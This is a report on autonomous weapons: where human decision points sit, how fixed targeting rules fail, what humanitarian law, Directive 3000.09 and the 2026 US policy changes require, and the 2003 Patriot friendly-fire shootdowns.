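# Human decision points in autonomous weapons when fixed rules fail, and human-machine teaming

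## Autonomous weapons, the rules they follow and the people who control them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. People still build it, choose where to send it and switch it on. After that, its sensors and software determine what it hits and when. Navies have had such guns for more than forty years, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive faster than a crew can react. Small drones with cameras and cheap computers have recently extended the idea to targets on the ground, possibly including people.

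Because nobody picks each target during the attack, designers and commanders must decide where people will make choices. A decision point is a moment in planning or carrying out an attack when a named person must or may decide. Human-machine teaming is the broader practice of designing systems in which people and machines work as one unit, share information and can shift tasks between them. Both matter most when the weapon's instructions no longer fit the situation.

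### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a binding definition of autonomous weapons, but the common definitions share a core. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the United Nations expert group that discusses lethal autonomous weapons, describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026 the group agreed on wording that specifies that this means intervention by a person operating the system. The US Defense Department's definition is similar, and it expressly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can override it.

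Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who or what selects the target. A remotely piloted drone does not count, because a pilot looks through its camera and chooses what to attack, though the aircraft may steer, hold its height and land by itself. Conn (2025), in a paper from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, points out that autonomous functions, from navigation to obstacle avoidance, are widespread in modern weapons, so their presence is little evidence of how a weapon selects targets.

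A homing missile also usually falls outside the definition, because a person picks the target and the missile follows it. Many drones in Ukraine work the same way. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes machine vision that stores an image of a target and stays locked on as the target moves, but cannot tell one kind of target from another without a person. Ukraine wanted this machine vision because jamming kept cutting the link between pilot and drone before the drone reached its target.

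Software that only recommends targets applies no force, so it is not a weapon in this sense. The difference can be small in practice, because a hurried officer may accept every recommendation unchecked, a tendency known as automation bias. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, counts land mines as autonomous weapons. They fit the literal definition because a pressure plate is a very simple targeting rule.

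### How a rule becomes a decision to fire

A fixed rule is an instruction, set before activation, for what the weapon may or must do under stated conditions. Such a rule can be illustrated with a gun that defends a base against rockets, such as the American C-RAM (Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar). *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of an expert meeting held by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), includes a paper on the C-RAM. The rule and numbers below are invented for illustration.

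Radar measures the position of an object in the air many times a second. If the object is at position p₁ and then, a short time Δt later, at p₂, its velocity is (p₂ − p₁)/Δt, which gives both speed and direction. Adding the pull of gravity, the software extends the path down to the ground and gets a predicted point of impact. Then it applies the rule:

> Fire if the object is moving faster than 150 metres per second, is descending towards the base, and is predicted to hit inside the defended area. Otherwise hold fire.

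Suppose an object covers 25 metres in a tenth of a second. That is 250 metres per second, so the first condition holds. It is coming down towards the base, and the software predicts it will land 80 metres inside the fence. All three conditions hold, so the gun fires. The gun does not fire at an equally fast rocket that is going to land in a field 400 metres outside the fence. It also does not fire at a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second, which is too slow to meet the first condition.

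The software tests for three measurable properties that incoming rockets have, but the rule doesn't mention rockets themselves. Whoever wrote the software assumed that nothing else over that base would have all three properties at once. When the gun "decides", it is only running this test.

### Written rules and learned models

Chatham House's *Disruption Anticipated* (2018) distinguishes automated from autonomous systems by the logic they use. An automated system follows if-then-else rules and always gives the same output for the same input. An autonomous system reasons by probability, making a best guess from its sensor data. The rocket-defence gun is automated by that distinction, but it is autonomous under the definition used here, which depends on who selects the target and not on the kind of software used.

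The difference in software still matters a great deal. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a New York Times report, gives the usual example of a system that trains on thousands of images until it can recognise categories such as "river", "military truck" or "person". Given a new image, it typically produces a score for each category, say 0.93 for "truck". Such a model handles variety that no written rule could cover, such as a truck half under a tree or covered in snow. However, no engineer can read through the model and find the conditions under which it will report a truck.

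Chatham House describes the resulting uncertainty as a range of behaviours from the same input, though for most image recognisers it comes from differences between inputs. A trained model will usually give the same picture the same score, but no two pictures taken in the field are identical, and a small change in light or angle can shift the score unpredictably.

Most real systems mix the two. Conn describes them as an amalgam of code, sensors and algorithms. Somebody has to write a rule that turns a model's score into an action, for instance that the weapon holds fire if the score is below 0.9, if the weapon has left its assigned area, or if its time has run out. The Russian drone in Kramer's report is an example. Ukrainian officials say that operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, that stored terrain images kept it on course, and that a learned model then looked for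 propane tanks. The destination, the list of target types and the model were all fixed before launch.

Written rules also cover what a machine does when something goes wrong. Chatham House cites the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone that can land itself if it loses communication. Landing is its fallback action, meaning what the machine does when it may not proceed and no person has answered.

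### The stages of an attack

An attack begins with planning, when people choose an objective, an area, a time and a weapon, and set the rules the weapon will follow. Then someone activates it. The remaining stages are to find possible targets, identify them, decide whether to attack, strike, and assess the result. For the gun, finding means detecting an object by radar, the three conditions cover both identifying and deciding, and assessing means checking whether the object has broken up or is still coming.

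The weapons discussed so far differ in who does which of these jobs.

| Stage | Remotely piloted drone | Drone that locks on | Rocket-defence gun | Drone in Kramer's report, as officials describe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Activate | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Find | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Identify | Person | Person | Machine | Machine |
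| Decide | Person | Person | Machine, unless a person stops it | Machine |
| Strike | Person | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Assess | Person | Person, if another drone is watching | Machine, then person | Nobody through the drone itself, which has no link |

In every column of the table, people do the planning and activation. The columns differ in the next three rows, and most of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether careful planning and activation can make up for a person's absence from those three steps.

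### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an autonomous weapon's attacks. A person "in the loop" must approve each attack. A person "on the loop" watches the weapon and can stop it. When people are "out of the loop", nobody can approve or stop attacks once the weapon is active.

If the operator is distracted or cut off, a weapon with an operator in the loop holds fire, while one with an operator on the loop fires. Militaries accept the second arrangement for defensive guns because there is so little time to respond. A rocket travelling at 250 metres per second and first detected 1,500 metres away arrives in six seconds. The gun needs some of that time to aim and hit the rocket, so an operator who had to approve the shot would have perhaps two or three seconds to read the display and judge whether to fire. An operator who wants to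 stop a shot has similarly little time, so a stop button may be less useful than it appears.

These phrases describe the person's position but not what that person knows. Meaningful human control, a standard meant to fill that gap, demands that people have enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to be responsible for it. An operator who approves forty targets an hour from a coloured box on a screen is in the loop but may have very little control in this sense. A commander who has seen the gun's test results, knows that the airspace is closed and switches the gun on for one hour may have more, even without approving a single shot. US policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) argues that it remains unclear what "appropriate" requires, especially when jamming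 cuts the link.

Kramer reports that rights groups and the Red Cross oppose AI weapons without a person in the loop, arguing that such weapons leave machines to interpret the law. Others reply that a weapon able to sense what it is about to hit is safer than an ordinary shell. The two sides disagree partly because one compares the weapon with a person who looks and decides, while the other compares it with a munition that can't sense its target. The same drone could do badly in the first comparison and well in the second.

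### What is in use in late 2026

Defensive systems are the most common autonomous weapons, according to TRENDS Research & Advisory. In Ukraine, both sides use machine vision at scale, but only to lock on after an operator has chosen the target, according to *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. Ukraine has gone somewhat further with small swarms. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, describes missions in which a person marks the area and the drones coordinate which one attacks and when. Whether such a swarm is an autonomous weapon depends on how narrowly the marked area specifies the target.

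Two reports describe fully autonomous drones killing people in Ukraine, and neither is settled. The older event became public in June 2026, when Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, described a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. He said ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* and other articles repeated his account, but it remains one industry source's claim, made two years after the event. Small Wars Journal notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it and that Ukraine's official position is that it fields no such weapons. There is a possible earlier case in Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that Kargu-2 drones had attacked fighters in 2020, though it is disputed whether those drones chose their own targets.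 Small Wars Journal overlooks this case when it says the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people in combat.

The evidence for the second event includes wreckage. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) summarises a Times report that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. As grounds for this belief, Meduza reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that none in the group of about six was transmitting, and that each carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputer. Ukrainian experts say they could read the stored terrain images and the code listing the target types.

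All of this comes from the Ukrainian side. Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model from the pictures, but this doesn't show what the computers were doing. Meduza also notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. According to Kramer, that drone hit a wall on its way to the station. If so, it did not select the people it killed, though it may have been selecting propane tanks. The missing antennas are the strongest evidence, because without a link nobody could have called the drone off, whatever its software was doing.

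Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces are also testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them. In October 2026, Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom* (2026) reported that military officials still said people make the decisions on lethal force, while developers warned that autonomous weapons were getting close. Fedorov and the officials can both be right if tests don't count as fielding.

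### Rules written in advance

A friendly jet, damaged and short of fuel, comes in steeply towards the runway inside the base at 160 metres per second. It meets all three of the gun's conditions: it is fast enough, it is descending towards the base, and its path ends inside the fence. Under the rule, the gun should fire. A fourth condition could require that the object is not sending a friendly identification signal, a check that air defences commonly have. But the damage that forced the steep approach may also have knocked out the jet's transmitter. Another condition could cover that case, but only once someone has thought of it.

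Using a learned model shifts the difficulty to the training images, which also date from before the attack. The officials who examined the Zaporizhzhia code described the kinds of object it would strike, but their published account mentions no check for people nearby.

Chatham House observes that when uncertainty is high, it is often hard to tell which set of rules applies. Its example of someone who coped is the airline captain who landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after judging that ditching was the better option. Its 2018 view of what computers can manage is now dated, but the problem of timing remains. People write a weapon's rules and choose its training data days or years before the attack, and they cannot foresee every case. When the weapon meets a case they missed, somebody may have only a few seconds to notice that the rule no longer fits.

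## What law and military policy require when a weapon reaches its limits

Suppose the damaged aircraft coming down towards the base is a civilian airliner instead of a friendly jet. It also meets the gun's three conditions. But unlike the friendly jet, the law of war protects it, and the attack has to stop once somebody realises what it is.

International humanitarian law and military policy set the standard for when a weapon must stop. The law, made up of the treaties and customs that limit how people may fight wars, binds every military but contains almost nothing about machines. Military policy covers machines in far more detail, but the government that wrote it can rewrite or waive it.

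### The duties in an attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its core duties as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Soldiers who have surrendered, or whose wounds keep them from fighting, also may not be attacked. This protection is hard to write as a fixed rule because a surrendering soldier wears the same uniform, and often has the same rifle, as a minute earlier.

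Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a truck full of ammunition is standing beside an inhabited house. Destroying it an hour before an enemy assault might justify some risk to the people inside. If the enemy has called off the assault, the same strike may well be unlawful. A camera would show the same truck and house in both cases, so somebody who knows the military situation has to judge the military advantage. That judgement can become outdated while the weapon is in the air.

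Article 57 of the protocol also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm down. Even after launch, their side must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

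This duty to cancel matters most when a weapon's instructions no longer fit the situation, but it is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because Article 57 does not specify to whom the facts must become apparent. The omission hardly matters when a pilot looks at the target and drops the bomb, but an autonomous weapon's camera may record a school bus that no person ever sees. On a narrow reading, nobody has then broken the rule, since the facts never became apparent to anyone. But that reading would give militaries a reason to arrange to know less. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians, and it is hard to see how a commander meets that requirement by choosing a weapon that reports nothing when one with a communications link would have sufficed.

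### How much intervention the duties imply

The law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making them, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, accepts that no treaty or custom mentions autonomous weapons, but derives a limit from the duties the law places on people. Replacing an operator with software does not remove those duties, so whoever bears one in an attack must be able to intervene enough to meet it.

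For McFarland, that ability means having enough information about the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough power to change what the weapon does as circumstances change. He uses "intervention" to mean direct handling of the weapon, such as assessing a target or pulling a trigger. He distinguishes this from wider controls that militaries also rely on, such as training, weapon reviews and rules of engagement (orders on when, where and against whom a military may use force).

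Read strictly, this argument would seem to make every weapon that nobody can recall unlawful, because nobody can cancel the attack. Yet militaries fire missiles that nobody can steer in flight, and leave mines unattended for long periods. McFarland treats the requirement as risk management. A soldier with a rifle complies with the law by using it properly, while the person responsible for an autonomous weapon complies by watching for developments that would make a violation too likely, and responding to them. He considers some risks peculiar to these weapons, including automated systems' tendency to fail in situations their developers did not prepare for, and runaway failures that nobody can stop.

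The longer a weapon that cannot be recalled is out of contact, the more likely it is that something will happen to make the attack unlawful, such as a bus stopping beside the target. If such events occur at random at an average rate of r per hour, the chance of at least one during t hours without contact is 1 − e^(−rt). Suppose, for illustration, that they occur about once an hour. The chance is then about 0.8 per cent for a shell that flies for 30 seconds and about 49 per cent for a drone out of contact for 40 minutes. If the rate at a remote site were one every 20 hours, the drone's figure would fall to about 3 per cent, but a mine left there for a month would almost certainly be present for at least one such event.

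Nobody can recall any of these weapons after launch, but their risks differ greatly, and a commander can lower them by choosing a shorter flight or a less busy area. Without recall, a person has to do most of the work just before launch, by judging whether the situation will stay stable for long enough.

The comparison with older weapons is limited, though. A shell lands roughly where somebody aimed it, so it endangers a bus only near that point, whereas a drone that searches an area might select the bus as its target. States' tolerance of mines is also a weak precedent, since most states later banned anti-personnel mines because they kept killing civilians.

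The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently had no antenna, so its operators could not recall it after launch. Under McFarland's approach, this alone does not make the launch unlawful. Its legality would depend on what the operators knew about the gas station and how likely civilians were to be there. Civilians come and go at a city gas station all day, so the case for launching such a weapon at one looks very weak. But McFarland gives no figure for acceptable risk, so in closer cases honest lawyers could apply his minimum and disagree.

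### What Directive 3000.09 requires

American policy is more specific about how weapons must be designed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This applies to both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

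The phrase does not mean that a person must approve each attack. If it did, the directive would not need to set out how officials may authorise autonomous weapons. The directive also refers to judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes", so a commander who sets where and when the weapon operates may already be exercising some of that judgment. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. As that term is usually used, this is wrong, because the directive allows weapons with an operator on the loop and even weapons with no supervising operator.

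The most useful clause for a failing rule requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". The first option is a fallback action, and the second is deferral, which means passing the decision to a person. The weapon can't continue without the person's answer, so it must stop if jamming has cut the link.

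For the rocket-defence gun, part of this is easy to build. If the commander switched the gun on for one hour, a timer can end the engagement after sixty minutes. A limit like "only while no friendly aircraft are landing" is harder, because the gun has no sensor for that, so someone would have to keep its flight schedule up to date. The damaged friendly jet passes every check the gun can make before firing. Shooting it down would violate only the commander's intention, which the gun cannot measure. The clause protects people only as far as designers have translated the commander's intentions into conditions the gun can detect.

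The directive's definition of failure includes "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", along with jamming, decoys and coding errors. The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to target. That definition covers the friendly jet, which the rules protecting civilians do not cover. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. A team that reviews the data every month might satisfy this requirement. The directive does not clearly require a monitor, meaning a separate component that watches the system in use, to detect trouble within seconds.

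The operator's display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show the system's status. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The first review includes a check that the weapon can stop or request operator input. The fielding review doesn't list that check again, though testing should still cover it. The rocket-defence gun would need neither review, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by rockets or similar objects. The directive doesn't cover mines at all. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. As the directive is written, the general design requirements would still apply under a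 waiver, but the senior officials would not check that they had been met.

### What the directive leaves undefined

The directive's glossary does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government called it a flexible term whose meaning could vary by weapon, by type of warfare and even by function within one weapon. A decent argument for this flexibility is that an operator with two seconds to stop a gun should not have to follow the same procedure as a planner with two days to study a building. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive, told NOTUS that its drafters wanted a text that could adapt to new technology.

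The drawback is that the directive gives designers no measurable standard to meet. It does not define an appropriate level of judgment precisely enough to settle whether an operator who approves forty targets an hour is exercising it, and it sets no number for "sufficient confidence". The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a gun that protects people from rockets, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable.

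The stop-or-ask clause does not specify what terminating means for a weapon already in flight, how long the weapon may wait for an answer, or what the operator needs to see before giving one. A vendor could therefore meet its wording by giving the operator only a flashing light and a button to approve.

It can also be unclear which weapons need senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons as uncertain, partly because it is unclear what counts as a "specific target group". In the directive's examples, a particular formation of tanks counts but a model of tank does not. The Ukrainian swarms whose operators mark an area fall somewhere between. A swarm looks semi-autonomous if its operator has seen three tanks in a clearing and marks the clearing, but if the operator marks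 a forest that probably contains tanks, it looks autonomous and would generally need senior approval under American rules.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that it was unclear who makes that decision. Under the directive, the military services submit their own weapons for review and can ask a working group for advice, so the service that wants the weapon seems to make the first judgement. Human Rights Watch also cited a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through senior review under the original 2012 directive. Perhaps no weapon had needed it, but outsiders could not check.

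### Changes to American policy in 2026

Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If vendors are not allowed to set their own limits, restrictions on how the military uses AI will depend more on law and policy.

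The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, the guidance on how its forces find, choose and attack targets. It approved the new version in April without publishing it, and what the public knows comes from internal documents that Bloomberg saw. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a human operator starts each action under the existing procedure, whereas under the new one AI systems would start some steps themselves while a person supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force.

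Both accounts can be true, because software might start a search or propose a target while an officer still approves the attack. But the change would move people from in the loop to on the loop for those earlier steps, and the officer would depend on work that no person had asked for. The doctrine's wording would show how far this goes.

On 5 June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to Small Wars Journal. That deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

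Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write much of the directive into law. Liang lists what it would require of a weapon:

- Human operators can supervise it, and can intervene or end its operation.
- Fail-safe mechanisms let people take manual control.
- The people controlling it receive adequate monitoring data.
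- It keeps records of the data and logic behind its target selection.

The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most valuable part for finding out where rules fail, because a near miss reveals a bad rule before anyone is killed, and people in one programme may never hear of near misses in another. The repository's usefulness would depend on honest reporting by operators and enough staff to follow up. The Pentagon's operational test office, which would have to check that the weapons work as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds.

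These provisions are more concrete than the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill keeps, but they mostly concern equipment and information. NOTUS points out that the text does not spell out what the human judgment would look like. A weapon could have every item on the list and still leave its operator only four seconds to use them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

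The House committee's version told the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but left more of the details to the Pentagon. On 8 December the two chambers each released a version of the full bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) indicates that they had not yet settled their differences. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones. Neither version was law by then, so designers should treat the Senate committee's list as a proposal. Earlier defence acts already require the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09 or waives the directive's reviews.

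### British and NATO wording

America's allies also qualify the human role with words like "appropriate", but they describe that role differently. The British military's 2024 rules require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. Wider British defence policy refers to meaningful human control, achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that clear human responsibility shall apply.

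Whether a policy requires judgment, oversight, responsibility or meaningful human control could affect how a weapon is designed. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no further involvement. Oversight suggests that someone monitors the weapon while it operates, which requires a communications link, a display and a person with time to watch it. Responsibility may require neither judgment nor oversight, since a military can hold an officer responsible for an attack that the officer never saw. Meaningful human control requires the most, because naming a responsible officer would not satisfy it.

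The difference in wording may matter little in practice. Each text allows for the circumstances, and a British officer and an American one might well operate the same gun in the same way. For a weapon that several allies will use together, it is safest to design for oversight during the attack, since a design that only supports judgment beforehand may not satisfy the British wording.

### The Geneva talks

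No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons fills these gaps, and none is likely before 2028. States have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon and whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reports. They instead gave their expert group 2027 and 2028 to work out an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a "significant step forward", while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the agreement as watered down after opposition from the United States, Russia and other large arms producers.

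The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Most participating governments said the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

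Russia is right that the existing duties apply, and McFarland derives a minimum standard from them. But his standard includes no figures for time, information or risk, and existing law leaves each military to set its own, usually in secret. A treaty could set some common figures. The objection is that negotiators would fix details that suit today's weapons and soon go out of date. A voluntary text would be easier to revise, but states could also ignore it more easily.

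The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on its law and policy blog, argues for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would not affect the rocket-defence gun but would forbid a drone that hunts soldiers, however good its operators' controls were. Directive 3000.09 is also stricter about autonomous weapons that target people, but it does not ban them. Its exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the targets are objects, so an autonomous weapon that uses lethal force against people needs senior approval.

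### A checklist for the design

People designing or judging human oversight can use these texts together as a checklist. Some items are American policy or proposals, which other countries' forces would have to adapt.

1. **Limits.** The commander's limits on time, area, targets and conditions exist in a form that the weapon can measure. Someone has listed the ones it cannot measure and assigned a person to watch them. (Directive 3000.09 for the limits; the assigned person is a practical addition.)
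2. **Stopping or asking.** When the weapon cannot stay within its limits, it stops or asks an operator, and it does not continue without an answer. (Directive 3000.09.)
3. **Cancelling.** A named person would learn that a target had become unlawful and could cancel or suspend the attack in time. (Article 57 and McFarland's minimum.)
4. **No recall.** If nobody can recall the weapon, a named person has judged before launch how likely the situation is to change during the time without contact, and has recorded the reasons. (An application of McFarland's risk management.)
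5. **Display and controls.** Operators can see what the weapon is doing and know how to switch its functions off. (Directive 3000.09.)
6. **Changes over time.** Someone checks whether the surroundings, the data or the way people use the weapon have drifted from what the testers assumed. (Directive 3000.09.)
7. **Records.** The weapon stores the data and logic behind each target selection, and its users report failures and near misses. (The Senate committee's proposal.)
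8. **Review.** Lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and senior officials have approved it or someone has documented why it is exempt. (Directive 3000.09.)

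## Finding where fixed rules will fail

Designers can build a weapon to stop or signal for human help at the right moment only if they have some idea of how its rules will fail. Rules fail in only a few ways, and designers who know what these are can check a weapon's instructions for each one.

### Five ways a rule fails

The table sorts the failures by cause. Most examples use the rocket-defence gun, now with a fourth condition, that the object is not sending a friendly identification signal.

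| Failure | Example | Could sensor data alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | A friendly jet's transmitter breaks, so the gun receives no friendly signal. | Sometimes, if another sensor or a later reading disagrees. Silence from a broken transmitter looks the same as silence from an enemy. |
| Unforeseen situation | An empty fuel tank falls from a passing aircraft towards the base, as fast as a rocket. The rule's authors had thought only of rockets and aircraft. | Sometimes, if the object looks unlike anything in the tests. Not if it meets every condition in the normal way. |
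| Conflicting rules | One rule requires firing at rockets that will land inside the fence. Another forbids firing across the helicopter lane. A rocket comes in across the lane. | Yes, if both rules use measurable conditions. The data cannot settle which rule should win. |
| Unsettled term | A rule permits force against a "hostile act". A man near a patrol fires a rifle. | No. A better picture may help, but somebody still has to decide what counts as hostile. |
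| Defeated purpose | A rocket will land on an empty runway inside the fence. Hitting it would drop fragments on crowded tents. | No, unless somebody has told the weapon where people are and what the rule is for. |

When a case fits more than one row, it helps to ask what would have corrected it. If the rule would have given the right answer with true facts, the facts were the problem. If the facts were true but the people who wrote the rule had never pictured such an object, the situation was unforeseen. In the case of the rocket over the runway, the facts are true and the rule was written for exactly that kind of object, but firing does more harm than holding fire.

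An enemy can create an unforeseen situation on purpose. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article on the history of military automation, describes how the computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on software for a planned American missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody can write such software without making assumptions about enemy weapons. An enemy who made those assumptions false on the day of battle would probably expose subtle but fatal errors, and nobody could test the shield realistically before then.

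Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* gives the example of the man with the rifle and points out that a quick look around might reveal a wolf hunting his goats. Seeing the wolf would settle whether he was hostile. But suppose he is firing over the patrol's heads to warn it off his land. Even if a camera recorded all of this perfectly, the patrol's officers might still disagree about whether it was a hostile act.

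Designers can look for each kind of failure before anyone uses the weapon. They can check for wrong facts by asking, for each condition, which broken part or missing message would give a false reading. They can look for unforeseen situations by listing every friendly or civilian thing that might meet all the conditions at once. Software can search for conflicts between rules, but the work grows quickly, since 20 rules make 190 pairs and 100 rules make 4,950. Some conflicts also appear only among three or more rules. Vague words like "hostile" and "reasonable" are easy to spot in an order. Somebody has to write down the purpose of each rule so that others can think of cases where obeying the rule would not serve that purpose.

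### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system of radars, launchers and missiles that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and the absence of a friendly identification signal. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and were so broad that a descending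 jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification transmitter had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery might have identified the jet by a second, unencrypted signal, but it had not loaded the codes for that.

The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it for identification and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The Cove puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew could not see the wider air picture, in which the other Tornado had a working signal, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

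*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story, reports that US Central Command also found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The main failure was wrong information, because a reply from the transmitter would have prevented the classification. But the broad criteria made the missing reply far more dangerous, and killing two allied airmen defeated the purpose of a rule meant to protect the coalition's own people.

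Commanders then apparently wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher. On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18 Hornets passed near Karbala on the way back to their carrier. A Patriot shot one down and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts of that launch differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's version, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. The matching reports made the operators more confident in the identification, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

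Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a track for a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the Hornet instead.

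In both versions, the operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Neither version gives the time they had to respond, though Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too fast for people to control each step.

If Hawley is right, the standby order was a decision point that failed. Commanders had added it as a safeguard, but it worked only if the officer remembered which mode the batteries were in. The instructions to fire automatically at missiles and to stay on standby until ordered otherwise were each defensible, but apparently nobody had thought through what "ready" would mean when both applied.

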